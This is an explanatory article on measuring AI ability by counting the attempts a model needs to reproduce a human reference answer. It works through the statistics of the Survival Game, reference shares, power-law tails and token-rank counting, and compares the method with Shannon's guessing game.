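# Evaluating AI on proofs, legal opinions and literature by counting attempts to a reference answer

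## Why compare with a known answer instead of checking every attempt?

Counting attempts to a reference answer is a way to evaluate AI systems on work that takes a lot of work to mark. Before the test, the evaluator picks one human-written answer, such as a published proof. The model's score depends on how many times it would fail before producing that answer. Zhan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) proposed the method in *Evaluating Intelligence via Trial and Error* as a less laborious version of the Survival Game, their framework for rating a system by how often it fails before it succeeds. They suggested using it for mathematical proofs, judges' legal opinions and literary works.

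An attempt is one complete answer from a model to a given problem, and verification means deciding whether an attempt is acceptable. Verification is manageable when a test allows one attempt per problem, but it can be most of the test's cost when the model keeps trying until it succeeds, because every failed attempt has to be checked too.

### Cheap verdicts and expensive ones

Computer code is easy to check without anyone reading it, because a programming problem can come with unit tests. These run the submitted code on known inputs and compare the outputs with the right ones. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) relied on such automatic checks and drew up to 10,000 attempts per problem from language models. Gemma-2B, a small model from Google, solved 0.02% of a set of competitive programming problems with one attempt each and 7.1% with 10,000. The same approach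 worked for proofs in Lean, a formal language that lets a program check every step.

Without such a checker, extra attempts bring much less. Brown and colleagues used an answer key to check attempts by the model Llama-3-8B-Instruct at MATH, a set of mathematics questions. At least one of 100 attempts had the right final answer for 82.9% of problems, and at least one of 10,000 did for 98.44%. They also tried selecting answers without the key, by majority vote or with a second model that scored each attempt. The method that improved more between 100 and 10,000 attempts rose only from 40.50% to 41.41% of problems correct.

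Most proofs are written in ordinary prose, so someone has to read them to check them. Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025), in *The Open Proof Corpus*, recruited 13 judges to mark proofs by language models as correct or incorrect. All 13 had competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad or reached the last stages of selection for it. Building the set of 5,062 graded proofs took four weeks, and most of the problems were at high-school level. At that pace, the 13 judges would need about eight weeks to grade 10,000 attempts at a single problem.

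Checking every attempt is even harder in research mathematics. The First Proof project tests AI systems on problems that mathematicians have solved but not yet published. Its first round, in February 2026, had no formal grading, and according to the Harvard Mathematics Department the organisers found some of the AI solutions "nearly impossible to vet for correctness". They brought in 30 specialists to referee the next round. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes how these referees graded 39 solutions at a two-day meeting, with two or three referees on each. That makes at least 78 reports, or 39 a day. If one system had made 10,000 attempts at each of the ten problems, two reports on each attempt would make 200,000 reports. At that rate, the same 30 people would need about fourteen years, working every day.

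The rules in First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) gave each system one attempt per question, which is understandable given that thirty reviewers again met for two days that October. Running the systems had meanwhile become much cheaper. First Proof (2026) reports that running OpenAI's system on all ten problems cost $117 in the second round and $36 in the third, with a newer model. The editors' note to Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026) describes the same imbalance in mathematical publishing, where AI has made papers easy to write but refereeing them still takes a lot of work.

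Experts can disagree about work that, unlike a proof, isn't simply right or wrong. In *GDPval* (2025), a test of AI on tasks from real occupations, experts ranked unlabelled pieces of work from their own field and agreed with one another 71% of the time. Each comparison took over an hour on average, so 10,000 of them would take one person about five years of full-time work.

Some legal drafting tasks have no pass mark. LexEval, a legal benchmark with 23 tasks, scores its four drafting tasks by ROUGE-L, which measures how much wording an answer shares with a reference answer. When the Stanford AIMS Lab turned LexEval into a table of right and wrong answers, it had to leave those four tasks out because nobody had specified how much overlap makes a draft correct. Anyone counting failures on such work must first define failure. The same is true of short stories, and someone also has to read each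 story to the end before judging it.

### The probability of a text

The alternative to all this reading relies on how language models produce text. A model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Given the question and the answer so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and these probabilities add up to 1. A program draws one token according to the probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again.

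The probability of a whole answer is therefore a product. Take an answer of three tokens, the last of them a marker that ends the text. Suppose the model gives these tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5, each computed with the earlier tokens already in place. The chance that the model writes exactly this answer is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.1. For an answer of n tokens,

p = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ,

where each factor is the probability of one token given the question and everything before that token.

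Now let the model make one attempt after another, each drawn afresh, with no memory of the earlier ones. The number of failures before the first success is the failure count, written X. Its average, E, follows from a short argument. With probability p the first attempt succeeds and there are no failures. With probability 1 − p there is one failure, after which the situation is exactly what it was at the start, with E more failures to expect. So E = (1 − p)(1 + E), which rearranges to

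E = (1 − p)/p.

For the three-token answer that is 0.9/0.1, or nine failures on average. If p is 0.001, it is 999.

The formula works for any kind of success. p is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and E is the expected number of failures before the first success, whether success means matching one particular text or giving any acceptable answer.

Researchers more often report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is acceptable. With independent attempts it equals 1 − (1 − p)^k. If p is 0.1, ten attempts give a pass@10 of about 65%, even though the average failure count is only nine; some runs of failures are much longer than the average. In a real test nobody knows p, so Brown and colleagues estimated pass@k from a sample. They generated N attempts at a problem, counted the C correct ones, and computed

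1 − (N − C choose k)/(N choose k).

The fraction is the chance that k attempts picked at random from the N are all failures. With ten attempts, two of them correct, and k = 3, it is 56/120, so pass@3 is about 53%. The result is then averaged over the problems. The formula requires C, the number of correct attempts, and finding C takes a verdict on each of the N attempts.

Those verdicts also have to be right, and this matters far more in a long run of failures than in an ordinary test. Dekoninck and colleagues had about a tenth of their proofs graded twice and, because the judges agreed on 90.4% of these, estimated that a single judge errs about 5% of the time. That is tolerable in their collection, where 43% of the proofs were correct. But suppose only one attempt in a thousand at a hard theorem is sound, and a judge wrongly passes 5% of the bad proofs and wrongly fails 5% of the good ones.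 On average, 999 attempts would fail before the first sound proof, but the judge would report a success after about 19 failures, and roughly 98% of the time that proof would be bad. Real judges probably do better than this on hopeless proofs, since their mistakes presumably cluster on near misses. Even so, when sound proofs are rare, a small rate of false passes can produce far more bad proofs marked correct than good ones. A program that checks whether two texts are identical makes no such mistakes and takes almost no computation.

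### Three ways to use a reference answer

A reference answer is a human-written solution that the evaluator chooses before the test. Evaluators use reference answers in several ways that are easy to confuse.

Zhan and colleagues proposed the method discussed here, which is to count attempts until the model reproduces the reference. They say the evaluator checks whether the model "can produce a known proof", not whether an output is a valid new one. No expert reads anything during the test, and every attempt that departs from the reference counts as a failure, however good it is.

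An evaluator can also measure the reference likelihood, which is the probability the model gives to the whole reference answer, without having the model make any attempts. A program feeds the model the reference text, reads off the probability of each token in turn, and multiplies these probabilities to get p. For anything longer than a phrase, the expected number of failures has to be calculated from p, because counting them directly would take too many attempts. Suppose a model gives every token of a 1,000-token proof a probability of 0.9. The product is about 1.7 × 10⁻⁴⁶, so the expected number of failures is nearly 6 × 10⁴⁵. No computer will ever run that many attempts, but computing the probabilities takes a single pass through the text. Zhan and colleagues also calculated failure counts from a model's scores, but they did so one token at a time and did not combine the results into a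 figure for the whole answer.

The main alternative to both is to have a judge read the attempt beside the reference and decide whether the attempt holds up. Dekoninck and colleagues used human judges and showed them the official solution wherever one was available. The judge may also be a model. The automatic grader in *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) is Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, working from a reference solution and grading guidelines, and Grayzel (2026), in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, tried cheaper models in the same role. Because the reference only helps the judge verify the attempt, an attempt can look nothing like it and still pass, but a person or model has to judge every attempt.

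### Acceptable answers and the reference answer

An answer is acceptable if a competent checker would pass it, whether or not it resembles the reference. For example, an acceptable proof that the whole numbers from 1 to n add up to n(n + 1)/2 can look very different from the reference proof.

In one well-known proof that 1 + 2 + ... + n = n(n + 1)/2, you write the sum forwards and then backwards underneath. Each column adds up to n + 1 and there are n columns, so twice the sum is n(n + 1). Another proof uses induction. The formula holds for n = 1, and if it holds for some n, then adding the next number gives n(n + 1)/2 + (n + 1), which equals (n + 1)(n + 2)/2, the formula for n + 1. Both proofs are complete, and they share almost no wording.

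Suppose a model writes a sound induction proof 60% of the time, a sound pairing proof 30% of the time, and something faulty the remaining 10%. Its chance of giving an acceptable answer is 0.9, and its expected number of failures before doing so is about 0.11, so it has no trouble with the theorem. Now suppose the reference is the pairing proof from a particular textbook, which the model reproduces word for word with probability 0.003. The number of failures before the reference, written X* to distinguish it from X, has an expected value of about 332, even though the model's ability is the same.

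Relaxing the rule to accept any pairing proof as a match would bring the expected count down to a little over two. But someone would then have to judge whether each attempt is a sound version of the pairing argument, which takes as much work as verifying every attempt.

If the reference is acceptable, X cannot exceed X*, since a model that has reached the reference has reached an acceptable answer. But a human-written reference can be wrong. A chart in the Proofs and Prompts post covers 656 mathematics preprints from before August 2026, and in 5.95% of them the review found a counterexample serious enough that a central claim needed reworking. An evaluator who picks a reference from the literature therefore still has to have it checked, but only once.

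Models can find acceptable answers that differ from the reference answer. One problem in First Proof's second round was whether a heat equation with random forcing can have more than one statistical equilibrium. The mathematicians who contributed the problem spent four to five weeks proving that the equation cannot. Abouzaid and colleagues report that one AI system solved it correctly with a new approach, different from the human solution, that impressed the referees. An evaluation that counted attempts to reach the human solution would have marked that proof as a failure.

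## How does the proposed method work, and what must be true for it to work?

The Survival Game (called the Intelligence Test in the first version of Zhan and colleagues' paper) is based on an analogy with natural selection, in which a species must find a way to stay alive before it runs out of attempts. Zhan and colleagues consider a system more intelligent at a task if it needs fewer attempts. An evaluator gives the system many problems of one kind and records the failure count X for each. The rating depends on the distribution of these counts, especially on how common very large ones are.

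### Failure counts and the three levels

Zhan and colleagues imagine a monkey that types at random until it has produced the works of Shakespeare, starting again whenever it departs from them. The monkey would finish eventually, because the number of possible texts is finite, but it would take too long for anyone to wait. Their Infinity Assumption therefore treats a failure count as infinite if it is close to the number of attempts needed to try every possibility, and as finite if it is far below that number. The monkey is in effect already taking a test with a reference answer, because it would have to start again even if it typed a good new play.

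For long texts, a failure count can be finite in this sense even when the model has no practical chance of writing the reference answer. A model that chooses among 100,000 tokens can write 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ different texts of 1,000 tokens. The failure count of nearly 6 × 10⁴⁵ calculated earlier for a 1,000-token proof is far smaller, so it counts as finite under the Infinity Assumption.

The framework has three levels, which depend on whether the failure count has a finite mean and a finite variance (the average squared distance from the mean). Zhan and colleagues link each level to a range of the decay rate α, which measures how quickly large failure counts become rare.

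| Level | Mean of X | Variance of X | Decay rate α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | infinite | infinite | 2 or less |
| Capable | finite | infinite | above 2, up to 3 |
| Autonomous | finite | finite | above 3 |

In the paper's interpretation, a system at the Capable Level can solve the task in principle, but its failure counts vary so much that someone has to supervise it. At the Autonomous Level, it finds solutions reliably enough to work alone. It could even train on those solutions without anyone supplying correct answers.

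### Why the thresholds are 2 and 3

The decay rate comes from a power law, a distribution in which

P(X = x) = Cx^(−α)

for every x above some minimum. The constant C makes the probabilities add up to 1. If α is 2, a failure count of 1,000 is 100 times rarer than a count of 100, and if α is 3 it is 1,000 times rarer. With both axes on a logarithmic scale, the distribution is a straight line that falls more steeply as α rises.

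The mean is the sum of each count multiplied by its probability. We can estimate this sum by grouping the counts into ranges that double in size, such as 100 to 200, 200 to 400 and 400 to 800. The range from x to 2x holds about x different counts. Each has a probability of roughly x^(−α), so it adds roughly x × x^(−α) to the mean. Ignoring constant factors, the whole range adds about x^(2−α).

When α is exactly 2, every range adds the same amount, and because there are infinitely many ranges, the total grows without limit. The total also grows without limit when α is below 2, because later ranges add more than earlier ones. When α is above 2, each range adds a fixed fraction of what the previous one added (half, if α is 3), so the total is finite. The variance depends on the mean of x², to which each range contributes about x^(3−α), so the variance is finite only when α is above 3.

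Any real set of failure counts has a finite average, but *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* explains that when a distribution's mean is infinite, the average of one sample is a poor guide to the average of the next, because an occasional huge value swamps the rest. The largest of n values typically grows as n^(1/(α−1)), where α is the decay rate. Testing ten times as many problems therefore makes the largest failure count about 100 times larger if α is 1.5, but less than five times larger if α is 2.5.

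Power laws with exponents of 3 or less, which have infinite variance, are quite common in nature, according to *Complex systems approach to natural language* (2024).

### One problem has no power law

If a model has a success chance p > 0 on a single problem, its failure count has a finite mean, (1 − p)/p, and a finite variance, (1 − p)/p². The chance that the first x attempts all fail is (1 − p)^x, which shrinks exponentially and so eventually falls below any power law. The power law in the Survival Game can therefore only come from pooling many problems with different success chances.

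Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, worked out when this pooling produces a power law. They used Brown and colleagues' data on Pythia, a family of small language models, attempting 128 problems from MATH. The chance that every attempt at a given problem failed fell exponentially with the number of attempts, but the average of that chance over all the problems followed a power law.

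They then proved that how fast the share of unsolved problems falls over many attempts depends on the problems with success chances close to zero. If the density of success chances p near zero is proportional to p^(b−1), the share of problems still unsolved after x attempts falls as x^(−b). Under mild conditions, the converse also holds. The decay rate in the Survival Game is b + 1 because it describes the chance of exactly x failures, while b describes the chance of at least x.

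The simplest example is a test on which a model's success chances are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The chance of at least x failures is then 1/(x + 1), and the chance of exactly x failures is

P(X = x) = 1/((x + 1)(x + 2)),

which falls as x^(−2). The mean is 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + ..., a sum that grows without limit, so the model is at the Limited Level. Yet half of all its attempts succeed, and with 99 attempts per problem it would solve 99% of the problems.

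A second model might have a 0.02 chance of success on every problem. It would fail 49 times on average before succeeding, but its failure counts would have an exponential tail, so it would be at the Autonomous Level. The Survival Game therefore ranks a model that nearly always fails on the first attempt above one that succeeds half the time. This ranking is defensible if the concern is getting stuck, because the first model has about one chance in 1,000 of failing 1,000 times in a row and the second has about one in 600 million. But someone who wanted a tool for everyday work would choose the first model.

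A model's level also depends on which problems the benchmark's designers choose. Schaeffer and colleagues conjecture that power laws appear partly because designers pick problems with a spread of difficulty, neither too easy nor too hard. A designer could raise any model to the Autonomous Level without changing it by removing every problem with a success chance below one in a thousand, because the remaining attempt counts would then have an exponential tail.

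Those very hard problems are also the hardest to measure. With 10,000 attempts per problem, an evaluator can't tell a success chance of one in a million from zero. Schaeffer and colleagues addressed this by fitting a curve to the whole distribution of success chances. In simulations, their method estimated the exponent with about a tenth of the error of the usual line-fitting.

### Replacing X with X*

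In the version that takes less work, which Zhan and colleagues call the Survival Game with References, the evaluator determines the level from the distribution of X*, the number of failures before the reference answer. They justify using X* in place of X with a theorem showing that X* is an upper bound on X, and that the two have the same decay rate if the Scale-Invariance Assumption holds.

With an acceptable reference, the upper bound holds on every run of attempts, so X* is at least as likely as X to exceed any given number. If X* has a finite mean and variance, so does X. Therefore, a model that reaches the Autonomous Level when measured with references is at that level.

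A poor result with references guarantees nothing, since the model may simply write differently from the author of the reference.

If the reference is wrong, the count no longer gives even an upper bound. Suppose a published proof contains an error, and a model has memorised it so well that half its attempts reproduce it, while only one in a hundred gives a sound proof. The expected number of failed attempts is then one before the reference and 99 before a sound proof.

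The second part of the theorem needs the Scale-Invariance Assumption, which itself has two halves. X must follow a power law, and X* must be proportional to X, so that X* = kX for one fixed k. Given both, the proof takes two lines:

P(X = x) = Cx^(−α)

P(kX = x) = P(X = x/k) = C(x/k)^(−α) = Ck^α x^(−α).

The factor Ck^α is a constant, so the second distribution is a power law with the same α. If k is 100, every failure count becomes 100 times larger. On a logarithmic plot, the line shifts to the right but its slope stays the same.

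A fixed k would preserve the three levels even if the counts did not follow a power law. Multiplying every count by k multiplies the mean by k and the variance by k², so finite values stay finite and infinite ones stay infinite. The power law makes the decay rate a single number, the same at every scale. *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* includes a proof that no other distribution keeps its shape under every change of scale.

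Zhan and colleagues support the first half of the assumption with their own test results and an analogy with avalanches in sandpiles. They have no evidence yet for the proportionality, and write that "We have not verified its correctness for now". They say that it depends on the references, the tasks and the systems under test.

The natural reading of the proportionality assumption, X* = kX, is that the ratio between the two expected counts is the same for every problem. The equation can't hold on every run, because X* would then be zero whenever X is zero, and a model that gave an acceptable answer at the first attempt would have to have given the reference. The model in the previous section proves the formula for 1 + 2 + ... + n correctly 90% of the time but reproduces one textbook's proof only 0.3% of the time, so on most runs its X is zero and its X* is in the tens or hundreds.

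### The reference share

This ratio is easy to work out when the model draws each attempt afresh. Let p be the chance that an attempt is acceptable. Let s be the reference share, the fraction of the model's acceptable answers, by probability, that are the reference. The chance that an attempt is the reference is then ps. Counting the successful attempt as well as the failures, the model needs 1/p attempts on average to reach an acceptable answer and 1/(ps) to reach the reference, so

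k = 1/s.

A fixed k therefore requires the same reference share on every problem. In the textbook example the share is 0.003/0.9, or one in 300, and k is 300.

Suppose the model has the same chance, 0.2, of giving an acceptable answer to each of two problems, so on average it fails four times before succeeding on either. On the first problem the reference share is 0.01, so the chance of hitting the reference is 0.002 and the expected number of failures before it is 499. On the second, the model has many more ways to write a good answer and the share is one in a million, so the expected number is about 5 million. The problems are equally hard for the model, but measured by X* the second is about 10,000 times harder.

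Differences in reference share, the fraction of a model's acceptable answers that match the reference, can also reverse a comparison between models. Suppose one model answers a question acceptably half the time, but in a style unlike the reference, so its reference share is one in a million. A weaker model answers acceptably only 5% of the time but writes much more like the reference, so its share is one in a thousand. The better model needs 2 million attempts on average to reach the reference, and the weaker one needs 20,000.

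Reference shares will differ between problems because some answers leave the writer more freedom than others. If a proof has ten places where two wordings are equally good, and a model picks either with equal probability, there are 1,024 versions of the proof even with everything else fixed, and each has a share of at most one in 1,024. With 20 such places, there are over a million versions. Longer proofs contain more of these choices, so k tends to grow with length, and it grows exponentially if the choices come at a steady rate.

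The token probabilities give the same result. The chance of producing the reference, ps, is the reference likelihood, so k equals p divided by that likelihood. If a model's every attempt is acceptable and it gives each token of the reference a probability of 0.9, k is about 38,000 for a 100-token reference and about 1.4 billion for a 200-token reference, so no single value of k works for both.

### When a varying ratio does no harm

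The method needs X* to have the same decay rate as X, which can happen even if k varies from problem to problem. The relevant mathematics is a 1965 result by the statistician Leo Breiman about the product of two independent random quantities. Risk theorists use it when a random discount multiplies a loss with a power-law tail. According to *A Breiman's theorem for conditional dependent random vector* (2024), Breiman first stated it for exponents between 0 and 1.

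The exponent a in Breiman's lemma describes how the chance that a quantity exceeds x falls as x grows. For a power law with decay rate α, that chance falls as x^(−a) with a = α − 1, so a decay rate of 2.5 gives a tail exponent of 1.5. *Simple models for multivariate regular variations and the Hüsler-Reiss Pareto distribution* (2017) gives a version of the lemma for any positive exponent. It assumes that R and Z are independent and never negative, that the chance that R exceeds x falls as x^(−a), apart from factors that change more slowly than any power of x, and that the average of Z^(a+ε) is finite for some positive ε. The product RZ then has a tail with the same exponent a.

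The idea of the proof, which *Tail indices for AX+B recursion with triangular matrices* (2018) sets out for a related result, is to fix the multiplier first and average over it afterwards. If Z has the value z, then RZ exceeds x exactly when R exceeds x/z. For large x the chance of that is about

c(x/z)^(−a) = cz^a x^(−a),

where c is a constant. Averaging over the possible values of z replaces z^a with its mean and leaves x^(−a) alone. The multiplier changes the height of the tail but not its exponent, provided that the mean of Z^a is finite. The extra ε deals with the slowly changing factors, and mathematicians have looked for ways to do without it. Denisov and Zwart (2007), in *On a theorem of Breiman and a class of random difference equations*, investigated when a weaker condition is enough, and *On the optimal prediction of extreme events* (2026) contains a sharp version that asks only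 for a finite mean of the a-th power.

The lemma applies directly to language models, although none of these works is about them. It explains why luck doesn't affect the decay rate. On a hard problem, the failure count is roughly 1/p multiplied by an exponentially distributed random factor with mean 1. Every positive power of that factor has a finite average, so the failure counts have the same tail exponent as 1/p, which agrees with Schaeffer and colleagues' theorem.

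Here the multiplier is the problem's k. If k is independent of X, and the average of k^(α−1+ε) is finite for some small positive ε, X* has the same decay rate as X. Any k with an upper limit meets the second condition. The ratio could therefore range from 100 on some problems to a million on others, as long as it was unrelated to their difficulty. The strongest argument for the method is that it can rely on this assumption, which is much weaker than the one Zhan and colleagues made.

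The lemma only describes what happens at very large counts. Suppose X follows a power law from 1 upwards with a decay rate of 2.5. Let k vary between 100 and a million, independently of X, with a quarter of the problems in each factor of ten. Most values of X are small, so X* is mostly a small multiple of k. About a quarter of the problems then have an X* in each factor of ten between 1,000 and a million, which means a decay rate of 1 rather than 2.5. An evaluator who fitted a line in that region would place a Capable model well within the Limited Level.

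The true decay rate of 2.5 appears only among problems with expected counts above a million attempts, which are about 7% of the set. A program can calculate counts this large from token probabilities. But the evaluator would need a large set of problems to get a reliable slope from so small a fraction, and would also need to know the count at which to start fitting.

A further difficulty is that evaluators have to use the lemma in reverse, since they observe X* and want to infer the decay rate of X. *Essays on regular variations in classical and free setup* (2011) discusses this converse. If a product has a power-law tail and one factor has a light enough tail, then under suitable conditions the other factor has the same exponent as the product. But an evaluator can't tell from X* alone whether the tail of k is light enough. To find out, they have to estimate reference shares, which requires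 verdicts on the model's attempts.

Independence is also doubtful, because hard theorems probably tend to have longer proofs, which have larger values of k. In an extreme case, k might grow in proportion to X, so X* would grow as X². The chance that X² exceeds x is the chance that X exceeds the square root of x, so the tail exponent halves. *Heavy tailed time series with extremal independence* (2013) cites the same halving as a well-known result for pairs of quantities that tend to be extreme together. A model with a decay rate of 4, well within the Autonomous Level, has a tail exponent of 3. Halving it gives 1.5, which corresponds to a decay rate of 2.5 and the Capable Level. A model with a true decay rate of 2.5 would fall to 1.75 and the Limited Level.

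If the references are acceptable, these errors can make the decay rate of X* too low but not too high, because X* is never smaller than X.

### What happens with long answers

The condition on the tail of k fails in a rather ordinary situation. Suppose k grows exponentially with the length of the reference, so that k = e^(cn) for an answer of n tokens. Suppose also that lengths have an exponential tail, with the chance that a reference is longer than n tokens equal to e^(−n/L). L is then roughly the mean length. For k to exceed x, the length must exceed (ln x)/c, so

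P(k > x) = e^(−(ln x)/(cL)) = x^(−1/(cL)).

So k follows a power law, with a decay rate of 1 + 1/(cL). *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* describes this as a general way for power laws to arise, in which one quantity grows exponentially with another that has an exponential distribution. In the classic application, a monkey hits typewriter keys at random, including the space bar, and the frequencies of the "words" it types follow a power law.

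As long as k and X are independent, X* takes its decay rate from whichever has the heavier tail. If that is k, Breiman's lemma applies with the roles of k and X exchanged. If the two tail exponents are equal, the product keeps that exponent, as *The eigenvalues of the sample covariance matrix* (2016) notes.

The effect is clearest for a perfect model, one whose every attempt is acceptable. Its X is always zero. Suppose it gives each token of a human-written reference a probability of 0.9. Then c is −ln 0.9, or about 0.105, and the decay rate of X* depends only on the lengths of the references:

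| L (roughly the mean length in tokens) | Decay rate of X* | Level with references |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.05 | Limited |
| 10 | 1.95 | Limited |
| 5 | 2.90 | Capable |
| 4 | 3.37 | Autonomous |

The same perfect model rises through all three levels as the references get shorter. With references of about 200 tokens, it would have to give each token of the human's wording a probability above 0.995 to leave the Limited Level and above 0.9975 to reach the Autonomous Level, and few people could reproduce the wording of their own proofs that reliably.

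The measured decay rate can also fail to reflect improvement in an imperfect model. Suppose training raised a model's true decay rate from 2.5 to 3.5 but did not change its predictions of the reference wording, given that an answer is acceptable. The model would move from the Capable Level to the Autonomous Level, but with 200-token references its measured decay rate would stay at 1.05. The measured rate would rise only if the model got better at predicting how the human author writes, because that lowers c.

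The lengths of real answers may not be exponentially distributed. If very long answers are more common than they would be under an exponential distribution, k has a tail heavier than any power law, and the decay rate of X* drops to 1 regardless of the model's ability. If the evaluator caps the length, k has an upper limit and Breiman's lemma applies again, at least for very large counts.

Choosing references of equal length narrows the spread of k but does not eliminate it. Suppose a perfect model's typical probability per token is 0.88 on some 200-token references and 0.92 on others. Then k is about 130 billion for the first group and about 17 million for the second, because any difference in predictability compounds over all 200 tokens. One-token answers would involve almost no compounding, and in their own tests Zhan and colleagues scored long answers one token at a time.

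## How are the attempts counted in practice?

Every system that Zhan and colleagues tested, whether it handled images or text, gives a score to each possible answer. They sorted the answers from highest score to lowest and treated this list as the order in which the system would try them. The failure count is the position of the reference answer minus one, so a reference in fourth place means three failures. In the language tests, no model wrote a proof, a legal opinion or a story.

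This makes sense when the list contains whole answers. In one test, a system has to identify a handwritten digit from 0 to 9. It scores all ten digits, and the right digit's position in the ranking shows how many wrong ones it would try first. A language model, however, scores tokens, and a proof can be hundreds of tokens long.

### One sentence, ten failure counts

For a long answer, a program gives the model the question and the first n tokens of the human answer. The failure count is the number of tokens the model scores above the human's next token. The program then adds the human's token to the text, even if the model scored another token higher, and moves on to the next position.

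Suppose the reference is a proof that √2 is irrational, and it begins "Assume that √2 equals a fraction in lowest terms." Treat each word as one token and the full stop as another. With invented ranks, the count might go like this:

| Human's next token | Tokens the model scores higher | Token rank | Failure count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume | Suppose, We | 3 | 2 |
| that | for | 2 | 1 |
| √2 | none | 1 | 0 |
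| equals | is, =, were, can, could | 6 | 5 |
| a | none | 1 | 0 |
| fraction | ratio, rational | 3 | 2 |
| in | a/b | 2 | 1 |
| lowest | none | 1 | 0 |
| terms | none | 1 | 0 |
| . | , | 2 | 1 |

The sentence gives ten failure counts, which add up to 12. The decay rate describes the distribution of these counts pooled with those from the other positions in the test. The Survival Game's definition assigns each count to a problem, but here each count is for a position in a text, so a long solution contributes many more counts than a short one.

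A few of the tests stay close to the original idea because their answers are short. One uses multiple-choice questions with ten options, and two use school arithmetic problems whose answer is a number of one or two digits. The writing tests, which include opinions by American courts, have much longer answers. To give the model enough context, Zhan and colleagues counted failures only after a long stretch of the human text, such as 1,000 words or more.

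### Why not count whole answers?

Counting whole answers directly would take far too many attempts. A common measure of how well a model predicts a text is its perplexity. A perplexity of 1.5 means that the model gives the actual next token a typical probability of 1/1.5, or two thirds (the typical value here is the geometric mean, which is the right average for numbers that we are going to multiply). For a proof of 400 tokens, roughly a page, the reference likelihood is

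(1/1.5)⁴⁰⁰ = 10^(−400 × 0.176) ≈ 10⁻⁷⁰.

A machine that had made a billion attempts per second since the Big Bang would have made about 4 × 10²⁶, which is far too few. For a 50-token answer, the same calculation gives a probability of 10^(−8.8), or about 1 in 640 million. Reaching one such reference, two or three sentences long, is possible in principle, but the model would have to write about 32 billion tokens. With 10,000 attempts per problem, the most that Brown and colleagues drew, an evaluator could expect to match references of up to about 22 tokens. These estimates don't apply to text that a model has memorised, such as the parts of some well-known books that researchers have extracted by repeated sampling.

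An evaluator doesn't have to use token ranks, because the pass through the text that produces them also produces the likelihood of the reference answer.

### What changes when tokens replace answers

The theorem on references guarantees that the failure count for the reference, X*, is never smaller than X, because a model that has written an acceptable reference has written an acceptable answer. The guarantee doesn't apply to token ranks, because a model that ranks the human's next token first has not written an answer.

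For example, a model might rank the human's token first at 399 positions of a 400-token proof, and 50th at the one position where the proof introduces its central trick. It then averages 49/400, or about 0.12, failures per token. But if the same model had to write the proof on its own, it might never produce the trick and fail a thousand times in a row.

Token ranks put an upper limit on the probability of the whole reference. If the human's token has rank r, r tokens are at least as probable as it is, and because probabilities add up to at most 1, its probability is at most 1/r. Multiplying the ranks in the table gives 432, so the model writes that exact sentence with a probability of at most 1 in 432. If it started from scratch on each attempt, it would fail at least 431 times on average before writing the sentence. The table has only 12 failures because the program corrects the text after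 every token, so the count is a sum over tokens rather than a product.

This correction also removes most of the difficulty of finding a proof. In the pairing proof of the formula for 1 + 2 + ... + n, the idea is to write the sum backwards under itself. Once the human text has done that, the rest is routine addition, which a model can predict well even if it could never have found the idea. A mistake at the twentieth token would ruin a real attempt, but here it adds a few failures at that position and the model continues from the correct text.

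The model loses points for harmless differences. In the table, "Suppose" ranks above "Assume" and counts as one failure, although the two words are interchangeable in a proof. Ranking "√3" above "√2" would also have counted as only one failure, even though it would have changed what was being proved.

The procedure also doesn't let the model reason before it answers, because the human answer comes straight after the question. Reasoning models write out their working before they commit to an answer. In the arithmetic tests, a model that would get the number right every time with a few lines of working can still rank the correct answer low, because it has to give the final number immediately.

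### Shannon's guessing game

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, used nearly the same procedure with people in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951). He asked a subject to guess the next character of an unfamiliar passage, either one of the 26 letters or a space, and to keep guessing until they got it right. He recorded the number of guesses and moved on to the next character.

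One of Shannon's passages begins "There is no reverse on a motorcycle". The subject needed 15 guesses for the first letter of "reverse" and 17 for the "v", but only one for the "e" between them and one for each of the three letters after the "v". Of the passage's 102 symbols, the subject got 79 on the first guess and 8 on the second, while 8 took more than five. In a simpler version with one guess per letter, Shannon noticed that mistakes were most common at the start of a word or syllable, because the text could continue in more ways there.

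To test how much the preceding text helps a person guess the next letter, Shannon took 100 short samples from a biography of Thomas Jefferson and let the subject consult a dictionary and tables of letter frequencies. The first guess was right 36% of the time when the subject knew the two preceding letters and 60% of the time when the subject knew 14. In a similar test with 100 known letters, it was right 80% of the time.

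Shannon wanted to estimate the entropy of English, which is the average number of binary digits (bits) per letter that the most efficient code would need to record a text. He pointed out that the guess counts contain all the information in the passage. An identical twin of the subject, who would make the same guesses in the same order, could use the counts to reconstruct it. The text's entropy therefore can't be higher than the number of bits needed to record the counts. If qᵢ is the share of letters that the subject finds on guess i, and H is the entropy per letter, then

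Σ i(qᵢ − qᵢ₊₁) log₂ i ≤ H ≤ −Σ qᵢ log₂ qᵢ.

Strictly, the lower bound holds only for someone who always guesses in the best possible order.

There are two bounds because different probabilities can produce the same guess counts, so the counts alone don't determine the entropy. Suppose a subject finds 80% of the letters on the first guess, 10% on the second and 10% on the third. Perhaps 70% of the letters were certain and the other 30% each had three equally likely candidates. The entropy is then 0.3 × log₂ 3, or 0.48 bits per letter, which is the lower bound. Or perhaps every letter had one candidate with a probability of 0.8 and two with 0.1 each, which gives the upper bound of 0.92 bits per letter.

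Token ranks lose the same information. Two models could have those same ranks on a 400-token answer, and so identical failure counts and decay rates, even if one gave the answer a probability of about 10⁻⁵⁷ and the other about 10⁻¹¹¹. Mahoney, in *Refining the Estimated Entropy of English by Shannon Game Simulation*, measured the loss by having a small neural network play the Shannon game on Thomas Hardy's novel *Far from the Madding Crowd*. The network's probabilities gave 2.06 bits per character, but its ranks alone only bounded the figure between 1.42 and 2.45.

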